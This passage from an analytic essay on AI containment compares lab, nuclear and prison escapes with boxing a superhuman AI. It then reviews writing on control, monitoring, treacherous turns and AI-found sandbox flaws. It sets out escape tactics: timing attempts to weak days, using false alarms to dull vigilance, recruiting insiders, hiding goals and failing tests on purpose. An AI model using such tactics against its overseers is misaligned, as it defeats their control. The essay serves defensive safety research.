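Laboratories match their barriers to the danger of the organism. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the standard American manual, describes four biosafety levels (BSLs). BSL-3 covers germs that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. Staff handle live samples in ventilated cabinets. The laboratory has two sets of self-closing doors, and fans draw air inwards so that leaks don't drift into the corridor. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous organisms, often those with no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into gas-tight cabinets. Filters clean the air before it leaves, and the laboratory must decontaminate all liquid waste.

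*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) identified published reports of 309 people infected in laboratories, and eight deaths. About 69 per cent of the infections followed procedural errors, such as choosing the wrong protective equipment or mishandling a specimen. Half the cases involved one type of *Salmonella*, and many of those people worked or studied in ordinary teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three infections involved organisms in the highest risk group.

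The review also lists 16 accidental escapes, 12 of which reached the outside environment. It gives a cause for 11 of the 16, and 10 of those were procedural errors. The largest began in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which had used expired disinfectant. It led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a disease that people usually catch from livestock.

By 2024, the published total of laboratory-acquired human infections since 2000 had reached 712. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, cite 70 reported leaks, going back to at least the 1950s, that caused outbreaks among the wider public. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people worked in the laboratories or how many accidents went unpublished. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's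 *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, laboratories working with the most tightly regulated organisms in the United States filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of these involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. If the number of people approved for such work in 2010, 10,639, was typical of the whole period, there was roughly one infection for every 6,800 years of individual work.

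Even experienced laboratory workers make mistakes. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in which most of the infected people were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years.

### SARS and the Pirbright drains

After the SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, the virus escaped from three laboratories in nine months. Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three escapes to procedural errors.

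| Place and date | Laboratory | People exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2003 | BSL-3 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan, December 2003 | BSL-4 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing, April 2004 | BSL-3 | 747 | 11 |

The laboratory levels come from *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. In Singapore, a student studying West Nile virus did not know that the sample also contained the SARS virus. In Taiwan, a researcher cleaned up spilled waste without proper protection. The Beijing outbreak most likely began when staff took virus they believed they had inactivated into a laboratory with weaker barriers. The mother of one infected researcher caught the disease and died.

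In Singapore and Beijing, the high-containment room gave no protection once staff had misclassified the material they were handling. An AI box could fail the same way if its operators copied out a file that they believed contained only test results.

The 2007 leak at Pirbright, in southern England, is the only escape on Blacksell and colleagues' list that they attribute to an engineering failure. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial shared the site, and both worked with the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle and other farm animals. Waste that might still contain live virus traveled through drains to a final treatment plant, so the drainpipes were a trusted component.

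The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) concluded that contaminated water had probably leaked into the soil. Building's *Final report says construction activities near the effluent drainage system caused contamination* reports that investigators found unsealed manholes and cracked pipes with tree roots growing through them. Heavy rain in July may have made the leak worse. Construction vehicles then probably carried contaminated soil along a road past the first infected farm. According to The Scientist, the safety regulator also found that the site had not adequately controlled the movement of people and vehicles.

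*Transmission pathways of foot-and-mouth disease virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* used genetic analysis to trace the outbreak to a strain that both organizations handled. The *Sixth Report* of Parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills says investigators could not establish which of them had released the strain, although Merial used far more of it.

People had known about the drains for years. WSWS (2007), a socialist news site, relays a Channel 4 News report that Merial wrote to the government about them in July 2004. A minister admitted that the two organizations had long disputed who should pay for repairs. Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak* reports that Iain Anderson's official review called the outbreak avoidable and criticized poor management and underfunding. Flaws in an AI developer's shared network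 could easily go unfixed in the same way if every team depends on the network and no team has the budget to repair it.

### How custodians keep track of nuclear material

Nuclear sites use fences, sensors, armed guards and vaults, and they screen the people who work inside. Under the two-person rule, two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon or sensitive material, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

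Plants that process nuclear material also keep accounts of it, much as a bank does with money. At the end of each period, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Nuclear plants check for missing material by comparing their records with what they measure, but the two can differ even when nothing is missing, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts are accurate to 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Accounting at such a plant can reveal a large, sudden theft but could miss several small ones. Developers who measure outgoing data to detect the theft of AI models have a similar difficulty, because a short message can hide in normal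 traffic even if a terabyte cannot.

Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, took advantage of this kind of error in 1992. He stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts, keeping within the losses that the plant's accounts allowed. The theft never showed up in the accounts, and police caught him by chance when they arrested some of his acquaintances for another theft.

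The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database contained 4,243 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2023, of which the agency judged 350 to be confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. Most of the incidents involved less dangerous material, such as radioactive sources from industry and medicine. There is no publicly confirmed theft of a complete nuclear weapon. Countries report incidents voluntarily, and nobody publishes how many opportunities for theft there were, so the database shows that custody sometimes fails but can't be used to calculate how often.

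### Minot and Y-12

On 29 August 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a bomber that was due to take them to Louisiana for retirement. All the missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. Someone there recognized the nuclear warheads about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage.

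The rules required several crews to check the warheads, and any of those checks could have stopped the flight. Investigators found that crews had skipped checks or done them badly, and that people at Minot had replaced the official procedures with informal ones. Each crew could assume that the one before it had verified the load. No enemy was involved and the weapons stayed in military hands, but their custodians did not know where they were for a day and a half.

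In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. They cut through several fences and reached the storage building, where they painted slogans and hammered on the outside wall but did not get inside. The Energy Department's inspector general found that some cameras had been broken for months and that guards had come to expect animals or weather because false alarms were so frequent. Guards inside the building heard the hammering but assumed it came from maintenance workers.

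The activists had no inside help and little technical skill. They succeeded because the site's barriers were in much worse condition than its managers believed. A boxed AI could benefit from similar neglect, and if it could set off false alarms, it could also teach its operators to ignore alarms.

### When insiders help

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, American scholars of nuclear security, collected lessons from many fields in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They report that insiders carried out or assisted nearly all the thefts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium whose circumstances are known. They warn managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organizations. They also warn against relying on background checks, since a reliable employee can later change or come under pressure.

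Laboratories face threats from insiders too. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before he could stand trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. Before he became a suspect, he had helped the FBI analyze samples for the investigation.

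The two-person rule is a good defense against one dishonest employee but not against a conspiracy. In 1984, two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards arranged to be on duty together and killed her. Bunn and Sagan use this case to show that insiders can coordinate even when an organization knows there is a danger. A rule that two people must approve an AI's release would have the same weakness if the AI could talk to both of them.

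Insiders can help a captive without sharing its aims. Mitchell was attached to the two prisoners, the Clinton guard apparently thought he was doing a small favor, and smugglers in many prisons want money. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems changed people's opinions, so an AI might recruit its own insiders. But most of the failures in these three fields happened without recruitment. Staff at Minot, Pirbright and Beijing made escapes possible without meaning to.

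Developers therefore need to limit what an honest but careless employee can do, as well as choose loyal gatekeepers. Searching everyone's bags at Clinton would have protected against both Mitchell and the guard, without anyone having to judge which of them to trust. The AI equivalent would be inspecting every file that leaves the box, whoever asks for it.

### What happens when barriers fail together

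If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 trials, the chance of all three failing together is one in a million.

Engineers who study nuclear reactors and other dangerous plants allow for causes that disable several barriers at once. In a simple version of their method, *p* is the chance that one barrier fails and *β* is the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting every barrier. The chance that all three fail is

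*P* = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]³.

With *p* at 1 per cent and *β* at 5 per cent, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is less than a millionth. The barriers therefore fail together about once in 2,000 trials, 500 times the rate given by simple multiplication. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Design, with each barrier failing once in 100 trials | Chance that all fail together |
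|---|---|
| Three barriers, no shared causes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers, 5 per cent of failures shared | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Ten barriers, 5 per cent of failures shared | 1 in 2,000 |
| Three barriers, 1 per cent of failures shared | About 1 in 9,900 |

Adding seven more barriers makes the system almost no safer here, while removing most of the shared causes makes it about five times safer. Poor maintenance was a shared cause at Y-12, where it weakened both the cameras and the guards' response to alarms. In an AI box, two software barriers may depend on the same kernel, as they did in PwnEscape. A monitor built from the same model as the AI it watches may have the same blind spots, and one manager under pressure to meet a deadline may have the authority to waive every check.

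A barrier that has already failed unnoticed is just as damaging. If a prison's night counts no longer detect missing prisoners, a system of three independent barriers really has two, and its chance of complete failure rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Managers may go on quoting the first figure because all three barriers still appear in the plan. Finding out requires testing each barrier separately, for example by secretly leaving a cell empty before a count or trying to send a harmless but forbidden file out of a sandbox.

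The calculation also assumes that failures happen at random. Suppose each trial is one day, and an AI can tell when every barrier is down. If failures never shared a cause, the AI would wait about 2,700 years on average. If 5 per cent of them did, it would wait about five and a half years. A developer running 100 such boxes, each with separate faults, would have every barrier down in one of them about every 20 days. An AI that could cause failures might need much less time.

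In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argues that adding guards to nuclear sites may reduce security, because each new guard is another possible insider threat and people make less effort when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. The repeated checks at Minot seem to have made people less careful in this way. This is a reason to combine different kinds of barriers, such as a physical one-way link and a human reviewer, rather than rely on several reviewers who all read the same summary.

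### How far the comparison with AI goes

Pathogen escapes from laboratories show how often ordinary mistakes breach containment, even when nothing inside is trying to get out. An AI box run with similar care would probably have at least as many openings, and a strategic AI, unlike a virus, could notice them.

Nuclear material can't talk to its guards or help itself escape, so every theft requires a person to start it. Prisoners are a closer match to a superhuman AI because they have always had a strong motive to escape, and they can watch routines, befriend staff and wait for a good moment. But prisoners as a group are no cleverer than their guards, so even the record of Category A prisoners is weak evidence about how well guards could hold a far better strategist than themselves.

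Prisons also benefit from how hard it is to stay free after escaping. An escaped prisoner has one recognizable body, needs food and shelter, and is usually a long way from safety. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Jeff Mellow* describes a study of 611 Americans who escaped in 2009, more than 92 per cent of whom were recaptured. *Catch 'em if you can* (Peterson, 2024) found a recapture rate above 91 per cent among 610 escapees. Prisons therefore work partly because most prisoners who get out are caught. An AI that had copied itself to several computers would be much harder to recapture, since the authorities would have to find every copy.

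In other ways, an AI would be easier to confine than a person. A prison has to provide visits, exercise, lawyers and medical care, which an AI doesn't need, and many escapes happen on the way to a court or hospital. Developers can also stop a program, search its complete memory and restart it from an earlier point. These advantages help only if developers use them, and the commercial pressures described in the previous section may lead them to give an AI far more contact with the outside than any Category A prisoner has.

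The escape rates of one in 6,200 and one in 6,800 therefore don't carry over to a boxed superhuman AI. The causes of failure are more useful because they depend on the people outside the container, who would be much the same for an AI. Security was often weakest when something crossed the boundary with permission, as with escorted prisoners, supposedly inactivated virus and the missiles at Minot. An AI's operators should therefore take special care whenever they move a file, a model or a piece of equipment out of the box. They should test what it is rather than trust an earlier label. Anthropic's evaluations went wrong in a similar way, when staff believed that a connected network was isolated.

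### Learning from failures that people survived

All three fields became safer partly by studying their accidents. Blacksell and colleagues describe an early review of 50 laboratory cases of typhoid, dating back to 1885. Investigators knew the cause of 23 cases, and 16 of those people had caught the disease while sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth. A cheap mechanical device could prevent such infections, and laboratories eventually banned mouth pipetting.

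British prisons went through something similar. In September 1994, six prisoners, five of them members of the Irish Republican Army, broke out of a special secure unit at Whitemoor, one of the country's most secure prisons. Three other dangerous prisoners escaped from Parkhurst the following January. Two official inquiries found poor searches and other lapses, and the prison service tightened its procedures. The 29-year period with only two Category A escapes began soon afterwards.

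Learning this way requires failures that people can survive and study. The Whitemoor prisoners were back in custody within hours, and vets eventually contained the Pirbright outbreak. If a vastly superior AI escaped, there might be no inquiry afterwards. Developers would have to learn from weaker systems and from failed escape attempts.

The sandbox incidents of 2026 gave them that opportunity, although OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier warnings. Under American rules, laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases for 11 infections, which gave safety officials about 58 reports to study for each infection. Where reporting is voluntary, many smaller events go unrecorded. AI developers could adopt a similar rule and report every unexplained connection and every barrier found switched off, even when nothing got out.

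## How long, and up to what level of capability, could restrictions hold?

People can usually recover from the escape of a weak system and learn from it, so it matters what level of capability a box can contain and for how long. Some writers who think no box would hold a superintelligence still want developers to box weaker systems, or to box a strong one for a few runs.

### Controlling options and incentives

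In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares confining an AI to hiring a contractor named Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer limits Bob's options by not giving him access to the company bank account, and social and legal penalties reduce his incentive to steal. But both protections weaken as Bob's abilities grow. If he is good enough at hacking, he may be able to get into the account without the employer knowing, and if he is good at avoiding detection, the penalties will not deter him much.

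Carlsmith concludes that security and monitoring must improve along with the most capable AI systems, though other AI systems could help. Weaker systems have more reason to cooperate because they have little chance of gaining power by force. Specialized systems may also be easier to control. A system good at medical research but poor at hacking and persuasion could still help cure cancer. But developers have strong incentives to build more capable systems, so a method that works only up to a certain level of capability will become obsolete unless people use the time it gives them to find a better one.

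### Containment that developers could afford

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought existing proposals for boxing a superintelligence were too burdensome for developers with competitors. Their paper, *The AGI Containment Problem*, argues that less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk, and grades them by the burden they impose. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits what the AI can do.

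Their main example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code, and a capable AI might do the same to set its score to the maximum. It might then exploit a flaw in the program that imitates the game console and run code on the server. Developers normally discover such abilities by testing, so they may have to test the AI before they know whether the test is safe.

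A container must withstand a system much more intelligent than its developers expect. Babcock and colleagues hoped their layered defenses would work for systems approaching human-level understanding of the world.

### Using a strong system only a few times

Alexey Turchin proposes limiting how often people use a powerful system. In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), he calculates that an oracle with a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error per question has a 90 per cent chance of answering 1,000 questions without one. He thinks the problems that need such a system, such as aging, might require only a limited number of answers.

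Turchin models his box on the layers of protection in a nuclear power plant. He estimates that 30 independent measures, each with a 90 per cent chance of failing, would have only a 4.2 per cent chance of all failing in a single escape attempt. But after 16 independent attempts, the chance of an escape would be about 50 per cent. His figures are assumptions, and a superhuman system might defeat many of the measures in the same way.

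Turchin also hopes to catch a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an apparently cooperative system begins to act against its owners. A system must think of hiding its thoughts before it can hide them, so a monitor might catch that first thought. But the monitor would have to understand what the system was thinking, which Turchin acknowledges is difficult with most neural networks.

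### How small risks add up

Suppose each run of a boxed AI has a one in a million chance of ending in an escape, independently of the others. The chance of at least one escape in a million runs is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

A million runs is a realistic number for a large developer. Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations alone covered 141,006 runs. If each run had a one-in-a-million risk of escape, the chance of at least one escape across those runs would be 13 per cent. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over a million runs, the risk per run would have to be about one in 100 million.

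The result changes if the runs share a fault or if the risk changes over time. Every case in the table starts with an average risk of one in a million per run.

| What happens to the risk | Chance of at least one escape in a million runs |
|---|---|
| It stays the same, and runs are independent | 63 per cent |
| Repairs halve it after every 100,000 runs | 18 per cent |
| Stronger models double it after every 100,000 runs | Almost certain |
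| It all comes from a fault that one box in 10,000 has, which lets 1 per cent of runs escape | 0.01 per cent |

In the last case, an escape is unlikely because the box probably does not have the fault. If it does, about 10,000 runs will escape unless someone stops them. For the same average risk, a fault shared between runs therefore makes a first escape less likely but makes others much more likely to follow. A fault shared between barriers instead raises the risk of each run.

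Turchin argues that any containment system will eventually break if people run millions of AIs for many years, but it need not if repairs keep reducing the risk. In one case where repairs repeatedly halve the risk per run, the chance of an escape would stay below 19 per cent even if the runs continued forever. If stronger models doubled that risk as often as repairs halved it, the risk per run would not fall over time, and the chance of an escape would reach 63 per cent after a million runs.

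### Why a clean record may say little

If escapes happen at random and none occurs in a million runs, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about three in a million per run. This inference would be unreliable for a strategically superior system, because it could choose when to attempt an escape.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is hostile. If a hostile model would make a visible escape attempt in 1 per cent of runs, 500 runs without an attempt would reduce that probability to about 0.16 per cent. But if a hostile model would behave perfectly until it had a much better opportunity, the same 500 runs would leave the probability at 20 per cent.

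Skill at hacking is different from skill at strategy. A system that hacks well but is impatient might attack every weakness it found and alert its operators. A good strategist could wait for a day when its confinement was unusually weak. Suppose an escape attempt would succeed one time in 1,000 on most days, but half the time on the one day a year when staff move the servers. An attempt on a random day would succeed about one time in 420, so a system that could recognize the right day would improve its chances more than 200-fold without getting any better at hacking.

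Even very simple programs can evolve to behave differently when they are tested. Carlsmith mentions an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognize, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some of them passed.

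Waiting is risky for an AI, since its developers may retrain it, replace it or repair the weakness it planned to exploit. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who proposed the encrypted box, adds that training for impressive results would weed out systems that hide their abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that a system could pretend to be weak for long, but such training would not stop a system from doing excellent work while hiding its goals.

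### The first critical attempt

In a list of dangers published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed on the "first critical try" with a dangerously capable system. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if a system that can kill everyone escapes, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. He expects some problems to appear only at that level of capability. For instance, operators cannot observe what a system would do with a real opportunity to overpower them until it has one.

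He also rejects using only weak systems, because another developer will eventually build a stronger one. On this view, a box that works for a few years helps only if people use those years to solve the underlying problem or to stop others from building dangerous systems.

Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt must succeed, but says people can still learn through trial and error beforehand. He expects abilities to grow gradually, so people will see slightly less capable systems before any system can decisively overpower humanity. Researchers can also study deception in weaker systems. However, he thinks companies will be able to build valuable products without solving the problem, so they may ignore what they learn.

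Christiano's reply is strongest for ordinary faults in confinement. Developers learned from the sandbox incidents of 2026 that shared services and open connections were dangerous, and they changed both. Such incidents are less useful as warnings of flaws that only a much stronger system could find, so their value depends partly on how much more capable each new model is than the last.

### When attackers and defenders both use AI

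The Firefox browser gives a rough idea of how large that step can be. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account by Mozilla, the browser's developer. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws, and soon afterwards an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 more. If Firefox had been used to confine Mythos Preview, a developer who had checked the browser only with Opus 4.6 would have missed hundreds of flaws that the new model could find.

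The two searches may not have been equally thorough, and most browser flaws do not allow an escape by themselves. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a more direct test of the sandbox. The model could assume it already controlled the process that displays websites, and could rewrite that process's code. It found some ways out, but Willison notes that Firefox's layered defenses stopped many of its attempts. This is good evidence that layered defenses can hold against a system that is very good at finding individual flaws.

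The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". He is right that a fixed program contains a finite number of flaws. Repairs can introduce new ones, but the process can still end. If one repair in ten introduced a new flaw, fixing 271 flaws and those introduced along the way would take about 301 repairs.

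It is harder to know when the flaws have run out, because a search may find nothing even when flaws remain that are too difficult for the searcher to find. Suppose two independent teams find 100 and 80 flaws, with 40 in common. If all the flaws are equally easy to find, there are probably about 200 in total, including about 60 that neither team found. But if some are too difficult for both teams, the true number is higher, and a stronger AI might find and use those flaws. Firefox also keeps changing, whereas a developer could leave a box's software almost unchanged for years.

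Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone repairs it. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla repaired nearly 20 times as many flaws in April as in an average month of 2025. Many smaller projects could not keep up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and repair them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects by 22 May, but only 97 had confirmed repairs.

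The program was then only weeks old, so many repairs may have followed. The total number of flaws is also uncertain. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck found that the published evidence covered only a small fraction of the claimed flaws and contained many discrepancies. VulnCheck still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

A developer with a boxed AI is better placed than the world as a whole, because the developer needs to repair only the box and can do so before running the AI. The millions of unrepaired computers elsewhere become dangerous if the AI escapes and finds them.

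Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that attackers' advantage will erode as flaws become easier to find. In the past, an attacker could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed, but defenders can now find such flaws easily too. This argument assumes that the defenders' AI is at least as good as the attacker's. A developer confining its newest and strongest model may have no other system that is as good at finding flaws.

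### Can defenders trust their helpers?

OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. People can check some of this work without trusting the model, for example by trying to reproduce a flaw it reports. But they cannot easily tell whether it found another flaw and did not report it, and its repairs may introduce new flaws.

Developers can test a helper by planting flaws for it to find. If the helper randomly withholds 10 per cent of the flaws it sees, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that it will fail to report at least one of 50 planted flaws. But a strategic helper might report everything except the one flaw it needed, or recognize which flaws were planted.

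Using several unrelated models to look for flaws is safer than using one. If two models each independently miss 10 per cent of flaws, together they miss 1 per cent, or about three of 271. Models from the same developer are less likely to be independent, since they may share training data and blind spots. Developers could also use an older, weaker model that they trust more, but it would miss more of the flaws that the new model can find.

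OpenAI's monitoring has the same difficulty. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People still decide when to stop a run, but they depend on AI systems to alert them to problems.

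Avoiding powerful helpers altogether would also have a drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that limiting the model's cyber abilities would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Developers may have to choose between trusted defenses that a new model can defeat and stronger defenses that they cannot fully check.

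### Where would each side draw the line?

Few writers give a precise level at which restrictions stop working.

| Source | Where restrictions become inadequate |
|---|---|
| *The AGI Containment Problem* | Light measures are unlikely to suffice for a system that has shown it can improve itself |
| Turchin | Most measures fail above the combined ability of about 1,000 people, while about ten may be safe |
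| Yudkowsky, for MIRI | A system much smarter than people can probably get out if they look at its outputs |
| Carlsmith | No fixed level, but security must keep up with the system's abilities |
| Christiano | No sharp threshold, but people would almost certainly lose control of extremely powerful, unaligned systems |

Turchin calls his lower figure an intuitive guess, based on how many people one boss can usually manage. Comparisons with humans are also misleading for systems with uneven abilities.

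GPT-6 Astra is already capable enough that software barriers need much more care. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, but its account of the model's development describes containing harmful actions as a second layer of defense behind alignment, so it does not expect containment to be enough on its own.

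Optimists can accept that software permissions may fail at this level of capability and still believe that other restrictions work, such as limiting the system to a fixed number of yes-or-no answers. They would consider that limit inadequate only if the answers themselves could cause unacceptable harm or the system found another channel.

Before testing a software box, a developer could decide to stop using it if a new model finds a way out that earlier models and human experts missed, and to resume only after rebuilding and retesting it. If models repeatedly failed to find a way out, optimists would be reassured. Pessimists would accept this evidence only for models too weak to hide a way out they had found, because a stronger model could fail the test on purpose.
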